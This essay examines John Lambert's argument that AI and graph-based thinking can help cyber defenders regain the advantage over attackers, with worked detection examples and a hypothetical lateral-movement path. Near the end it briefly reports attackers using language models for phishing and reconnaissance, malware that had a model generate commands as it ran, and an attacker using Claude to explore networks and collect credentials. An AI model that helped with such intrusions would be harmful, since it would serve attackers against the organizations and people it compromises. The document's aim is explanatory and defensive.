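# John Lambert on whether generative AI favors cyber attackers or defenders

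## John Lambert and the attacker's advantage before generative AI

John Lambert is a computer security specialist at Microsoft and the founder of the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Center (MSTIC), which tracks the criminal and government-backed hackers who attack the company's customers. Since 2023 he has argued that artificial intelligence can help defenders of computer systems take the advantage from attackers. It was already the common view that attackers had the advantage, and Lambert himself had given a much-quoted reason for it.

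According to Globes's *How threat intelligence became key to Microsoft's computer security* (2022), Lambert began his career at IBM, where he had last pick of the assignments and got security because nobody else wanted it. He moved to Microsoft in 2000, spent ten years in the group that checked its products for security flaws, and founded MSTIC in 2014. He ran it until June 2022, then became global head of threat intelligence and security research. The BlueHat Podcast's listing for his October 2023 keynote, *BlueHat Oct 23 Day 1 Keynote*, gives his title as Corporate Vice President and Security Fellow. By December 2025 he was also a chief technology officer.

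### The balance between attack and defense

The offense-defense balance describes whether a given level of effort achieves more for those who attack computer systems or for those who protect them. Robert Jervis, a scholar of international relations, proposed the idea in 1978 as a way to judge how likely states are to go to war, since they have more reason to attack when attacking is more effective than defending. On land, the rule of thumb favors the defender, because an invader needs about three soldiers for each of the defender's. Andrew Lohn writes in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that people commonly believe attackers have the advantage in computer networks, but he finds no consensus among scholars.

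*Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (Rebecca Slayton, 2017) defines the balance between offense and defense more exactly, comparing the benefit of attacking minus its cost with the benefit of defending minus its cost. On this definition, a balance exists only for a particular operation between particular opponents, not for cyberspace as a whole. Slayton's main case is Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage of Iran's uranium centrifuges, which probably cost the attackers more than it cost Iran and set the nuclear program back by less than three months. Sabotaging machinery requires knowledge of how it works, which engineers often haven't written down. Breaking in and copying data costs far less.

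Defenders work from security signals, also called telemetry, which are the records of activity that devices, accounts, networks and cloud services send them. Lambert had an early success with an unlikely signal, the crash reports that Microsoft used to fix bugs and was receiving at a rate of about a billion a month. In 2007 he saw that some of the crashes were failed attacks. An attacker with a zero-day, a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, cannot test the attack on the victim's machine first, so it may hit the wrong version of Windows or Office and crash it. A year later such reports led Lambert to a Windows flaw so serious that Microsoft broke its monthly schedule to issue a fix.

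Work like this produces threat intelligence, which is organized knowledge of attackers, their methods and the traces they leave. According to Microsoft's summary of a talk by Lambert in January 2020, threat intelligence is meant to give organizations context about the threats they face and help them decide what to deal with first.

Attackers still got in through the flaw after Microsoft found it and released a fix in 2008. According to Globes, some 400 million users installed the fix within a week. Two months later, a worm called Conficker used the same flaw to attack millions of computers whose owners had not installed it, including machines belonging to the German army and the Royal Navy.

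The oldest argument for the attacker's advantage is that an attacker can use any one flaw the defender has missed, while the defender has to find them all. In Lohn's thought experiment, a superior defender identifies and blocks a million possible techniques, and an inferior attacker thinks of only a thousand. If one of the thousand is missing from the million, the attacker has a way in. Repeated attempts also help the attacker. If, for illustration, each attempt independently has a 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. To bring that down to 1 percent, the defender has to cut the chance per attempt to about one in ten thousand.

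Lohn collects eight further arguments that attackers have the advantage. Attackers choose the victim, the moment and the goal, so a criminal seeking a ransom can pick whichever hospital or school has the weakest protection. Defenders have to keep systems running, so they cannot restart them whenever a fix arrives. The fix may itself do damage, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike did in 2024 when it grounded flights. Defenders also tend to need approval before they wipe a machine or buy a tool.

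He also finds nine arguments for the defender, but does not weigh the two sets against each other. Defenders build the systems under attack and can monitor almost any part of them. An intruder usually has to pass several barriers, which favors the defender. If each of four independent barriers stops half of all attempts, only one attempt in sixteen gets through. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, by Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone (2025), summarizes a 2019 model by Garfinkel and Dafoe in which extra investment by both sides helps the attacker when budgets are small and the defender when they are large. A fixed system contains a finite number of flaws, so a defender who spends enough can plausibly find every one. Murphy and Stone point out that real systems keep changing and new software brings new flaws. Still, the model suggests that the attacker's advantage depends on how much defenders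 do. Slayton goes further and attributes most failures of defense to bad management.

### Lists and graphs

Lambert's own explanation was about how defenders picture their networks. It started as a tweet, and he published the full argument on Microsoft's website on April 26, 2015, under the title *Defenders think in lists. Attackers think in graphs*. He added in the title that attackers win as long as this is true.

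He used "lists" to mean the inventories in which defenders record what they own, usually sorted by importance so that the most valuable machines get the most protection. In mathematics, a graph is a set of points with links between them. In an attack graph, the points are machines, accounts and permissions, and the links show how an intruder could move from one to the next. Each link has a direction, because an account may give access to a server but not the reverse. Lateral movement is an intruder's progress along these links from the first compromised machine or account to others in the same organization.

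Many of the links come from ordinary sign-ins. When someone logs on to a Windows machine in certain common ways, the machine keeps their password or a substitute that works just as well, and whoever controls the machine can steal it. Lambert's simplest case is an administrator named Bob who manages a domain controller, the server that controls who may sign in across a network. If Bob does this from a poorly protected workstation, anyone who takes over the workstation can take over the domain controller. So can anyone who takes over the account of another administrator of that workstation, and those administrators sign in to other machines too.

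His larger example begins with a terminal server, a shared machine on which hundreds of people work remotely. An intruder there can collect credentials as people log on. Two of the users administer two workstations. On each workstation the intruder finds someone else's credential, and both of those people administer the server that the company most wants to protect. The path has only a few steps, and nobody planned it. Lambert concluded that every machine and account on such a path needs the same protection as the target, whatever its rank in the inventory. He called such a group an equivalence class.

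Other links are harder to see. If many machines share a local administrator password, an attacker who compromises one can get into the rest. Attackers can send malware to office computers through the print server that supplies their drivers. A person who uses the same password on two separate networks creates a link between them that no network diagram will show.

### An illustration: the help-desk laptop

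A hypothetical company has a thousand machines and ranks them by importance. The right-hand column shows what an attack graph would add.

| Machine | Purpose | Rank on the list | What it opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password server | Checks every sign-in | 1 | Every account |
| Payroll system | Pays staff | 2 | Nothing further |
| Backup server | Keeps nightly copies | 40 | A copy of the password database |
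| Help-desk laptop | Answers staff questions | 900 | A stored credential for the backup server |

A security team working down the list spends first on the password server and payroll, gets to the backup server later, and may never get to the laptop. Each rank makes sense on its own, since the laptop holds no valuable data. But a backup administrator once signed in to the laptop to fix a problem, and the administrator's credential is still stored there.

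One morning a help-desk worker opens a malicious attachment. The intruder takes over the laptop, finds the credential, signs in to the backup server as its administrator and copies the password database. From there the intruder can work toward any account in the company:

help-desk laptop → administrator's credential → backup server → copy of the password database

After the attachment, no step requires a software flaw, and the sign-in to the backup server looks legitimate. The intruder never touches the password server, where the company spent most of the money. Security specialists use the term "blast radius" for everything an intruder could reach from one compromised machine, account or credential, and the blast radius of the laptop ranked 900th is the whole company.

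Removing one link closes the path. The team can delete the stored credential, change the password in case someone has already taken it, and let administrators sign in only from separate, well-protected workstations. The laptop is still as easy to break into, but an intruder who does so gains access only to the laptop.

It also matters where the team cuts off access. Suppose forty help-desk laptops hold the same credential for the backup server. Cleaning one laptop leaves thirty-nine paths open, but if the server requires a second proof of identity that the laptops do not hold, that single change closes all forty. Someone who sees only the list cannot find this change, because the list does not show that the laptops and the backup server are connected.

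Lambert's advice in the 2015 post follows the same logic. He told defenders to turn their lists into graphs and then prune them by having fewer administrators, granting their powers only when a task needs them, dividing the network into compartments, requiring two-factor sign-in and changing credentials regularly.

The backup server in the example is a common kind of target. In February 2016 Lambert returned to the subject in *How InfoSec Security Controls Create Vulnerability*, where he observed that intruders often go after the tools that are supposed to protect the data. A scanner that checks every machine for weaknesses may use a "god account" with administrator rights on all of them. Another team backs up the scanner and so has rights over it, and a third team manages that team's computers. Because the IT department divides its work this way, an intruder who compromises any of these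 teams has a route to all the machines.

### From the maxim to the question of 2023

Lambert meant the maxim to be conditional. He wrote in the 2015 post that defenders "can have the upper hand", because they can know their whole network while an intruder has to learn it piece by piece. But many defenders work from an old diagram or an incomplete inventory, while attackers study the network as it is. Lohn quotes Rob Joyce, who once led the US National Security Agency's hacking team, as saying that his people took the time to know a network better than those who designed and secured it.

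The post supports its claim with reasoning and an example network. It does not measure how many real breaches followed such paths, or how many a graph would have prevented. It mostly covers what happens after a break-in and offers less on keeping intruders out. *The Dangers Of Linear Thinking* (2016), a mostly admiring article from the security company Rapid7, concedes that the line does not sum up everything that is hard about defense.

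Software soon put the idea into practice. In 2016 Andy Robbins and two colleagues released BloodHound, a free program that maps attack paths through corporate networks. Robbins reports in *How Graphs Changed The Way Hackers Attack* that it finds in seconds what had taken days or weeks to find by hand. Both defenders and the consultants who test them by attacking adopted it. Defenders could now easily think in graphs, but so could anyone else who downloaded the program and got far enough into a network to run it, so it is hard to say which side gained more.

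Even with such tools, both sides depended on skilled people. Murphy and Stone argue that before AI, the number of attacks was limited by the supply of trained attackers, not by a shortage of weak targets. They cite an estimate that turning a newly found flaw into a working attack took about three weeks on average. Many companies were open to attack in the meantime. In a British government survey they quote, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40 percent used two-factor sign-in. Many such companies may have escaped because attackers had not yet targeted them. Defenders were also short of people, and small organizations could not afford staff to watch their networks day and night.

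Generative AI, meaning AI that produces text, code or images on request, seemed likely to ease the shortage for both attackers and defenders. In the January 2020 talk, before the chatbots arrived, Lambert had already described AI that was speeding up Microsoft's defenses and warned that the same technology could spread disinformation through faked images and speech. In April 2023, he wrote in *Security is Only as Good as Your Threat Intelligence* that generative AI would "upskill defenders everywhere". It could also upskill attackers, because an assistant that explains a network to an inexperienced defender can explain it to an inexperienced intruder. Faster work would help attackers find a path sooner and defenders close it sooner. It was unclear which side would gain more.

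## Lambert in 2023 on threat intelligence, data and AI

Lambert begins his April 2023 essay by saying that defenders were finding intruders sooner than before. He thought people in computer security heard such good news too seldom. He expected defenders to improve faster once they combined threat intelligence with AI and large amounts of data. The essay is short, and some steps of its argument are only a sentence long.

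### From cheap storage to trained models

The argument starts with competition among cloud companies, which had made it much cheaper to store and search records. Defenders could therefore afford to collect more detail and to add records from applications, sign-in systems and cloud services to those from their computers. An intruder who leaves no trace in one of these sources may leave one in another.

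Analysts then search the records for attacks. In the copy of the essay on Microsoft's website, Lambert adds that the company was tracking more than 300 attacker groups, over 160 of them linked to governments. He wanted the analysts to work with data scientists and with specialists in geopolitics and disinformation, so they could recognize an attack in progress and guess where it would go next.

A machine-learning model learns to separate harmful activity from harmless activity by training on examples that people have already labeled, and analysts' findings supply those labels. If an analyst establishes that a series of sign-ins was the work of an intruder, that series becomes an example of an attack. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until similar activity gets a high score. The trained model can then check every new record for the same pattern,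 which an analyst wouldn't have time to do.

Lambert put the number of signals at 65 trillion. Microsoft (2023) gives this as a daily figure in its October *Digital Defense Report*, or more than 750 million a second, and reports having more than 10,000 security staff. That is about 6.5 billion signals per staff member per day, so people can look at only a tiny fraction of them. The total is a poor measure of protection because most signals presumably record ordinary activity.

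Lambert's work on crash reports in 2007 had followed much the same sequence without a trained model. According to Globes, it began when a customer reported an attack, and Lambert and other engineers then recognized the same type of attack in crashes on other computers.

### Three levels of ransomware detection

Lambert's main example was human-operated ransomware. In these attacks, criminals move through a network by hand, then encrypt the victim's files and demand payment to unlock them. Most of the traces they leave could also have an innocent explanation. A human investigator has to piece them together, which takes time the victim may not have. Lambert proposed using AI to do this faster by combining evidence from three levels.

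At the organization level, software tracks activity over time and looks for statistical anomalies. At the network level, it builds a graph of activity across devices, automating the graph-based thinking that Lambert urged on defenders in 2015. At the device level, it monitors behavior and compares it with what analysts know about attackers, looking for acts that are strong evidence of an attack by themselves. Lambert does not give examples, but a sudden rise in failed sign-ins would fit the organization level, one account connecting to a dozen machines in a row would fit the network level, and a program that deletes backups would fit the device level.

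### How weak signs add up

Some invented numbers show why it helps to combine the levels. Suppose a company has a million devices and 100 of them are under attack, or one in 10,000. Software watches for three warning signs:

- The first appears on 60 percent of attacked devices and 2 percent of healthy ones, so it is 30 times likelier on an attacked device.
- The second appears on 60 percent and 3 percent, a ratio of 20.
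- The third appears on 50 percent and 2 percent, a ratio of 25.

If the signs are independent, the numbers work out as follows.

| Signs on the device | Attacked devices | Healthy devices | Share under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any or none | 100 | 999,900 | 0.01% |
| First | 60 | 19,998 | 0.3% |
| First and second | 36 | 600 | 5.7% |
| All three | 18 | 12 | 60% |

The first sign is of little use alone, because healthy devices are so numerous that nearly 20,000 of them show it too. All three signs together leave only 30 devices to check, and 18 of those are under attack. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. It multiplies the starting odds of an attack by the ratio for each sign:

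1/9,999 × 30 × 20 × 25 ≈ 1.5

Odds of 1.5 to 1 are a probability of 60 percent.

But 82 of the 100 attacked devices do not show all three signs. If the security team investigates every device with at least two signs, it catches 60 of the attacks but also has to check about 1,600 healthy devices. Someone still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each additional attack caught.

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent both among attacked devices and among healthy ones. Suppose technicians are repairing 200 healthy devices remotely, and the repair work sets off all three signs. About 212 healthy devices now show all three, and the share under attack drops from 60 percent to about 8 percent, although each sign alone is almost as informative as before. In the extreme case, the second and third signs appear exactly when the first does, so they add no information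 and the probability stays at 0.3 percent.

It can help the defender if attacks that cause one sign tend to cause the others. If 50 attacked devices show all three signs instead of 18, the share of devices with all three signs that are under attack rises to about 81 percent. A model can learn such connections from enough confirmed cases, which is one reason Lambert's labels matter as much as the volume of signals.

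### From single tasks to assistants

Older machine learning models do most detection of this kind. Lambert called them "task-based AI" and gave as examples models that detect phishing and models that detect password spraying, in which an attacker tries a few common passwords on many accounts. These models worked deep inside security products, so customers had benefited from them but could not interact with them. He expected generative AI to change that and to raise the skills of defenders everywhere.

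Microsoft was then introducing an assistant of this type called Security Copilot. Lambert's colleague Vasu Jakkal says in ITP's *Microsoft's Vasu Jakkal* that it draws on the same 65 trillion signals and on human threat intelligence. A defender can type a question about a threat, or paste in code and ask whether it is safe. Microsoft also expected language models to turn complex data into plain-language findings and to give analysts new chances to learn.

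Lambert had reason to think defenders needed help with the data they already had. In the same month, he announced that Microsoft would name groups of attackers after weather, so that an Iranian group it had called Phosphorus became Mint Sandstorm. The Record quotes him as saying that customers and researchers faced "an overwhelming amount of threat intelligence data". More data would do little for them unless something helped them understand it. Trials to test whether AI assistants provide that help came later.

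The two uses of AI affect the offense-defense balance differently, because detection depends on records that Microsoft has and most intruders lack, while attackers can also use a general assistant. Lambert writes in the essay that AI helps defense keep up with "the rate of attack". He does not discuss attackers' use of AI or claim that defenders will gain more from it.

Tom Burt, then Microsoft's corporate vice president for customer security and trust, went further in Microsoft's October report. He was sure that attackers would use AI to refine phishing messages and develop malware. But he expected AI-powered defense to help "reverse the tide of cyberattacks" and wrote that AI promised defenders a lasting technological advantage.

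### Dwell time as evidence

As evidence that defenders were already improving, Lambert cited dwell time, the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. Intruders could once go unnoticed for months, but the median dwell time had fallen to 20 days. He credited better intelligence, better tools and more resources.

Generative AI can have contributed very little to this. *Cybersecurity implications of generative AI* (2024), from the New Zealand government's NCSC, dates its wider adoption to early 2023, only months before the essay appeared. At most, the figure is evidence for the value of threat intelligence and older machine learning.

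It is weak evidence even for those. A ransomware gang reveals itself when it demands payment, which ends its dwell time even if the victim had noticed nothing. If a gang that used to spend 40 days inside a network now needs only five, dwell time falls by 35 days but the victim is no better protected. Lambert told Globes in 2022 that Iranian hackers tried to act quickly, before a network's defenders understood what had happened. His colleague Sherrod DeGrippo reported shorter dwell times in *2023 threat intelligence year in review*, along with more attacks than ever and nimbler, more evasive methods. Lambert does not give a count of the intrusions that defenders stopped before any damage, which would be better evidence.

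### New attacks and old logs

A model that learns from past attacks may miss a new kind of attack. Attackers can also look ordinary. Microsoft's *2023 Threat Intelligence Year in Review*, to which Lambert contributed brief comments, describes groups that use programs already on the victim's device instead of custom malware. Administrators may use the same programs, so the activity is hard to tell from routine work. If this cut the ratio for the third sign in the worked example from 25 to 5, the probability given all three signs would fall from 60 percent to 23 percent.

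The first of Lambert's three levels is a partial answer, because software can look for unusual activity without labeled examples of attacks. But unusual activity is often harmless. Anis Trabelsi, a data scientist, describes a related problem in Orange Cyberdefense's *Security Navigator 2025*. His system checks web traffic every 15 minutes for beaconing, the periodic contact between an infected machine and the attacker's server. Legitimate programs also contact their servers at regular intervals, and some attackers send their traffic through trusted sites.

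Another answer is that attackers repeat themselves. Jessica Payne, whom Microsoft interviewed for a passage in Lambert's essay, says that many ransomware attackers share techniques and exploit common weaknesses. Almost all of them take over an account with extensive rights. A label from one gang's attack can therefore help catch another gang.

Payne used the point to argue for prevention. Some organizations that switched on a set of Windows rules against commonly abused behavior had 70 percent fewer incidents, and these rules do not require generative AI. She added that prevention makes detection easier because it reduces noise on the network. In the worked example, if half as many healthy devices showed the third sign, 75 percent of the devices with all three signs would be under attack, up from 60 percent.

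Defenders can also look back for attacks they missed, as Lambert discussed in his October 2023 keynote at BlueHat, Microsoft's security conference. The BlueHat Podcast summarizes two of his ideas. "Hunting until closure" means systematically investigating an attacker's actions to learn more about what the attacker did. "Time travel breach detection" means using historical logs to trace earlier actions.

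If analysts learn in October that a group has been using a certain server since March, they can search the logs for connections to it and find intrusions that no model flagged at the time. A company that deletes its logs after 90 days can search back only to July, so the cheap storage in Lambert's essay matters here too. The podcast's summary of the keynote contains nothing about AI, and this kind of search works without AI. Still, each old intrusion that analysts confirm could become another label for a model.

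### Van der Walt's objection

Charl van der Walt, head of security research at Orange Cyberdefense, doubted that defenders' data would help them much in the contest over generative AI. He was responding to a common industry claim, in ITPro's *Generative AI's cybersecurity potential is clear* (December 2024), and did not name Lambert. He accepted that data had helped defenders significantly, but through established tools that detect intrusions on devices and networks. If defenders were going to benefit from machine learning in general, he said, "that would have already happened".

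He also thought the old asymmetry would hold even if AI helped defenders recognize fake messages. If both sides sped up, he expected attackers to gain more, mainly by sending more messages and less by making them more convincing. Orange Cyberdefense concludes more generally that any technology that raises productivity is likely to benefit attackers more than defenders. This was largely a prediction based on the asymmetry, since van der Walt had not yet seen attackers use AI to do anything they could not have done before.

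Van der Walt and Lambert mostly agree about the past. Lambert wrote that machine learning was already common in defense. If better detection caused the shorter dwell times, they are the sort of benefit that van der Walt thought should have appeared. Lambert's text also suggests that this benefit could be incomplete because customers could not interact with the older models, so they gained only from the tasks that engineers had built the models to do. Cheaper storage had increased the amount of data, and if a shortage of skill kept defenders from using the rest of it, an assistant could help them use more.

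The asymmetry is also weaker once an intruder is inside, as in Lambert's ransomware example, because the attacker then has to cross the network without being noticed. In the worked example, 92 of the 100 attacked devices show at least one warning sign. About 68,000 healthy devices do too, so the defender benefits only if software or staff can sort through the warnings.

Van der Walt's doubt about generative AI is harder to answer from the essay. Lambert gives a reason to expect defenders to become more skillful, but doesn't explain why attackers would not improve at the same rate. Jakkal's description of Security Copilot suggests a possible reason, which is that an assistant with access to a defender's records can answer questions about the network that an outsider's assistant cannot. In April 2023 that was still a promise about a new product, and Lambert offered no results from its use.

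## Lambert since 2024 on attack graphs, AI and regaining the advantage

Lambert's known public statements on the subject since 2024 are a few remarks to a reporter in November 2024 and an essay in December 2025. Both concern what defenders can know about their own systems.

He made the remarks while Microsoft was promoting Security Exposure Management, a product that draws attack graphs for customers, at its Ignite conference. According to VentureBeat's *Ignite 2024*, Lambert repeated his maxim about lists and graphs and said the aim was "giving defenders a complete map of their environment". The product starts with a graph of everything the customer owns and adds known vulnerabilities, threat intelligence and possible attack paths. Defenders can then see how far a compromise could spread and deal with the worst risks first.

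Microsoft says that when a scan finds a session cookie on a laptop, this graph links the laptop to the cookie and the cookie to the user. A session cookie is a small piece of data that a website gives a browser when someone signs in, and it proves on later requests that they have already signed in. Anyone who steals the cookie may be able to act as that user without knowing the password.

Lambert also told VentureBeat, "May the best attack graph win." The article is largely about competition between Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Cisco and other companies that sell such graphs, so he may have meant their products. If he meant attackers and defenders, he was conceding that defenders need more than a graph, because attackers have graphs too. His quoted remarks don't mention AI, but his colleague Vasu Jakkal told VentureBeat that defenders needed both graphs and generative AI.

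### The algebras of defense

AI has a larger part in Lambert's December 2025 essay, *Changing the physics of cyber defense*. He begins with the problem of scattered evidence. Each part of a computer system keeps its own log, so an intruder who passes through five parts leaves a piece of the trail in each. Defenders have to put the pieces together, and can then graph where the intruder went. They can compare that graph with the attack graph to see what the intruder could reach next.

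Lambert writes that thinking in graphs puts defenders on "more even footing" with attackers. He wants more than even footing, so he proposes that defenders keep their data in four forms, which he calls the "algebras of defense". He does not explain the word "algebra", but database specialists use "relational algebra" for the operations that select and combine rows of tables. Each form of data similarly has its own operations, which make some questions easy to answer.

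Lambert gives example questions only for graphs. The other questions below are typical uses of the forms he names.

| Form | Contents | Typical question |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | Events in rows and columns | Which accounts signed in from this address last week? |
| Graphs | Links between machines, accounts and permissions | Can someone get from this account to that server? |
| Anomalies | Departures from a normal pattern | Is this unusual for this account? |
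| Vectors | Activity described by lists of numbers | Which past activity does this resemble? |

Most defenders work with tables, and Microsoft was still adding the last two forms, anomalies and vectors, when Lambert wrote. His phrase "anomalies and vectors over time" may mean that the vectors track changes in activity or only that Microsoft would add them gradually.

He expects AI to use all four forms too, for example to decide what counts as an anomaly. It would apply the intuitions of human experts in "a much more highly dimensional space". A model can compare hundreds of characteristics of two sign-ins at once, where a person can compare only a few. Lambert doesn't specify what kind of AI would do this or report any results. By August 2026 Microsoft had added attack graphs to Sentinel, its product for collecting and searching logs. Cyber Magazine (2026) described the benefits of giving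 such graphs to AI agents.

### One suspicious sign-in

Suppose a company records 20,000 sign-ins a day. At 2:14 one morning, someone connecting from a rented server abroad uses a valid session cookie to open the company's file service as Dana, who works in accounts. The service does not require a password because the cookie shows that Dana has already signed in.

An analyst first searches the tables. The address is new to the company and does not appear in its threat intelligence. Dana last signed in from the office the previous afternoon. She could be traveling, or someone could have stolen her cookie.

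Next, the analyst checks for anomalies. Dana has never worked at this hour or from this country, but about 100 sign-ins a day are unusual in similar ways. If the company has one real intrusion a week, only about one in 700 unusual sign-ins is an intrusion. A speaker on Microsoft's threat intelligence podcast in March 2024 advised looking only for the kinds of anomaly that are likely to be malicious, since people "do weird things on computers, all day every day".

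The graph shows that Dana's account manages an old invoicing application that can read every mailbox in the finance department. The analyst follows the links in the other direction and finds that her cookie is stored on one laptop, along with the cookies of two colleagues. The analyst now knows which laptop to examine and which other accounts a thief might control. In *Defending Office 365 with Graph Analytics*, Microsoft engineers report that they made faster and more accurate decisions when they reviewed alerts as connected clusters.

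For the vectors, the company counts four kinds of action in each ten-minute period and compares the counts with those from Dana's usual work and an earlier intrusion.

| Period | Files opened | Searches | Messages sent | Permission changes | Similarity to Dana's usual work | Similarity to earlier intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana's usual work | 8 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.35 |
| Earlier intrusion | 2 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 0.35 | 1.00 |
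| First ten minutes | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Next ten minutes | 1 | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0.20 | 0.98 |

The similarity score is 1 when two periods have the same mix of actions and 0 when they have no kind of action in common. To calculate it, the software multiplies the matching counts, adds the results and divides by the lengths of the two vectors. For the last row and Dana's usual work, this is

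(1×8 + 8×1 + 0×4 + 4×0) / (9 × 9) = 16/81 ≈ 0.20

The activity in the first ten minutes could be Dana's. The activity in the next ten looks very much like the earlier intrusion, so the analyst has good reason to cancel all three users' sessions and disconnect the laptop. A patient intruder who copied Dana's habits would be harder to catch this way.

An analyst can do all of this without generative AI, but at 20 minutes per case, each day's 100 unusual sign-ins would take 33 hours, more than four full shifts. An AI agent that ran the same checks could leave the analyst with only the few cases that need a decision. This fits Lambert's description of the new tools as a way to reduce "the cost and effort" of defense.

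### What defenders have to do first

Much of the essay is about security hygiene, the routine work of patching, removing unused accounts, limiting permissions and requiring strong sign-in. Lambert asks for an accurate, real-time inventory of devices, applications and identities, since defenders cannot protect what they don't know about. He also wants them to retire old systems, delete abandoned accounts and servers, and keep reviewing who has access to what. The inventory supplies the points on an attack graph, and the other measures remove points or links. In Dana's company, a permissions review might have revealed the invoicing application before the thief found it.

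He recommends phishing-resistant sign-in, which uses a physical key or similar credential that works only with the genuine site, so a victim cannot give it away on a fake page. This would not have stopped the thief in the example, because the site issues the cookie after the sign-in check. Another of his measures, allowing administrators to sign in only from known, well-protected places on the network, might have stopped the thief. If the company applied that rule to everyone who manages an application, the stolen cookie would not work from a rented server, and the attempt would be a clear warning.

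Lambert expects such rules to make a network more predictable and remove the noise intruders hide in. He accepts that some intruders will still get through, so organizations also need analysts who understand how attackers behave. He wants companies to share what they learn about attacks, including with competitors, and says this has become much more common over the past decade. For example, another company could have shared the information about the earlier intrusion in the table.

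Few of these measures need AI. Marcus Hutchins, who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, argues in MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026) that the defenses that stop even the fastest attacks don't need AI. Lambert gives AI a larger role, but as help for defenders who also take the other measures.

His wording is conditional throughout, and he never writes that AI by its nature favors defenders. He writes that defenders "can" shift the physics of defense by thinking in graphs, making their networks difficult to cross and sharing intelligence, and that with AI as a partner "we can reclaim the advantage". The phrase "maintaining the advantage" suggests that defenders already have it, but "retake" and "reclaim" imply that they do not.

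He could not establish that from the essay anyway, because it does not mention attackers' use of AI. In Slayton's terms, the balance depends on the benefits and costs to both sides. Lambert explains how AI could make defense cheaper and how good hygiene makes attacks more expensive, but not how much cheaper AI makes attacks.

### Who has the better map

Lambert's argument depends on defenders knowing their own systems better than an outsider can, which Microsoft itself has had trouble doing. *Blueprint for a Modern Defense Stack* (Goet, 2026) reports on a keynote in which Raviv Tamir, a Microsoft vice president, described an attacker who found a forgotten application with excessive permissions and used it to get into Microsoft's core systems. The application was in a tenant, a separate area of Microsoft's cloud, that someone had created years earlier for demonstrations or testing. When Microsoft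 looked for similar tenants, it found more than a million, many without full security coverage. In some cases, attackers seemed to understand Microsoft's systems more completely than its own defenders.

Small gaps in a map can matter a great deal because an intruder needs only one path. If a map includes 95 percent of the real links, with the gaps scattered at random, it has a 0.95⁴, or about 81 percent, chance of showing all of a four-link path. If 20 separate paths of this length lead to a valuable server, the map will on average miss part of nearly four of them, and the chance that it shows all 20 in full is below 2 percent.

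Still, the second proof of identity that protected the backup server in the help-desk example would also block paths missing from the map. The defender then has to know every way into the most valuable systems, a much smaller task than mapping the whole network. Tamir put such systems at roughly 1 percent of the total. Each exploratory step an intruder takes may also alert the defender.

AI can help intruders learn a network faster, although it does not give them the defender's logs. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes Russian malware, discovered in Ukraine in July 2025, that used a language model to generate reconnaissance commands as it ran. The next month, Anthropic reported that an attacker had used its Claude model to explore networks and collect credentials.

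An intruder may also steal the defender's attack graph. A complete graph would be especially useful to an intruder among the security tools that Lambert warned about in 2016, because it shows every route that the defender has found but not yet closed. The 2025 essay does not discuss how to protect the graph.

### Miessler on context

Unlike Lambert, the security writer Daniel Miessler offers a reason why AI might help defenders more. In *Who Will AI Help More—Attackers or Defenders?* (2023), he argues that the side that best understands the target will win. He calls this understanding "context", and it includes the organization's networks, applications, users and policies. In his view, once a defender's AI has that context and keeps it up to date, an outsider's AI will always be behind.

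Miessler expected attackers to benefit first because they could immediately start automating attacks with public information about their targets, while language models could not yet handle the context of a whole company. He guessed that attackers would lead for three to five years from when he published this on July 21, 2023, so the most capable defenders would take over between July 2026 and July 2028. The security expert Bruce Schneier quoted the conclusion and agreed with it in *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance* (2025).

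Miessler also expected less advanced defenders to wait much longer, and attackers to keep their advantage over any organization without such an AI system. Lambert sets similar conditions but gives no date. He writes as if defenders could begin to regain the advantage now, and does not predict a period in which attackers gain more.

By late 2026 the earliest date in Miessler's range had passed, but he still thought attackers were ahead. In a September 2026 note on the original article, he attributed their advantage mainly to the bureaucracy defenders work within. This weakens the claim that context decides who wins. A defender may find a dangerous permission in seconds but wait two weeks for approval to remove it, while an intruder can use it the same day.

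To reduce such delays, Microsoft lets software act before people investigate. According to Goet, Tamir described automated systems that took hundreds of defensive actions within 50 minutes during one attack. Microsoft has turned on this automated response by default for some threats, including ransomware. The company accepts some wrong decisions in order to respond faster, and a more accurate map should reduce them.

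### Phishing, reconnaissance and new exploits

In his published case, Lambert says little about attackers' main uses of AI. In the 2025 essay he mentions phishing only when he recommends phishing-resistant sign-in. He notes that attackers draw graphs of their targets, but not that AI could help them do it. He also does not discuss AI that writes exploits, the code that takes advantage of a software flaw.

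Lambert's Microsoft colleague Rob Lefferts has been more direct, telling CTech that language models had already changed how attackers work. Attackers can now avoid the bad grammar that used to give many phishing messages away. Better phishing only slightly weakens Lambert's argument, since he wants defenders to restrict what an intruder can reach from any one account.

New exploits are a harder problem because they can add links missing from the defender's map. Two machines may share no account or permission but still be connected by an unreported flaw. Microsoft warns that AI models can find weaknesses on their own and combine several less serious ones into a working attack, though it also expects the same abilities to help defenders find and fix flaws sooner. A team that ranks flaws by severity may leave the less serious ones until last, as the company in the earlier example neglected its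 help-desk laptop. Lambert's advice to look at connections still applies, but defenders would have to keep redrawing the map as AI finds new flaws.

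## What attackers and defenders had gained from AI by late 2026

In February 2024, Microsoft and OpenAI described how five government-backed hacking groups had used language models. A Russian military group researched satellites and radar. A North Korean group looked for experts on North Korea and drafted text, probably for phishing them. An Iranian group wrote phishing emails and asked for help with code, and two Chinese groups used the models for research, scripts and translation. Microsoft concluded that attackers were treating AI as "another productivity tool", and neither company had seen a particularly novel attack. The companies closed the groups' accounts. Their evidence came largely from models they could monitor, so they could easily have missed a group that ran a model on its own computers.

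By March 2026 such uses were routine. Microsoft reported that month that attackers mostly used AI to produce text, code and images, while people still chose the targets and decided what to deploy. Some attackers were experimenting with AI agents, but not yet at scale. Microsoft's *Threat actor abuse of AI accelerates from tool to cyberattack surface* (2026) adds that attackers were pursuing the same goals as before, but faster and on a larger scale. The first documented case of automated ransomware extortion followed in early July.

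### Phishing and false identities

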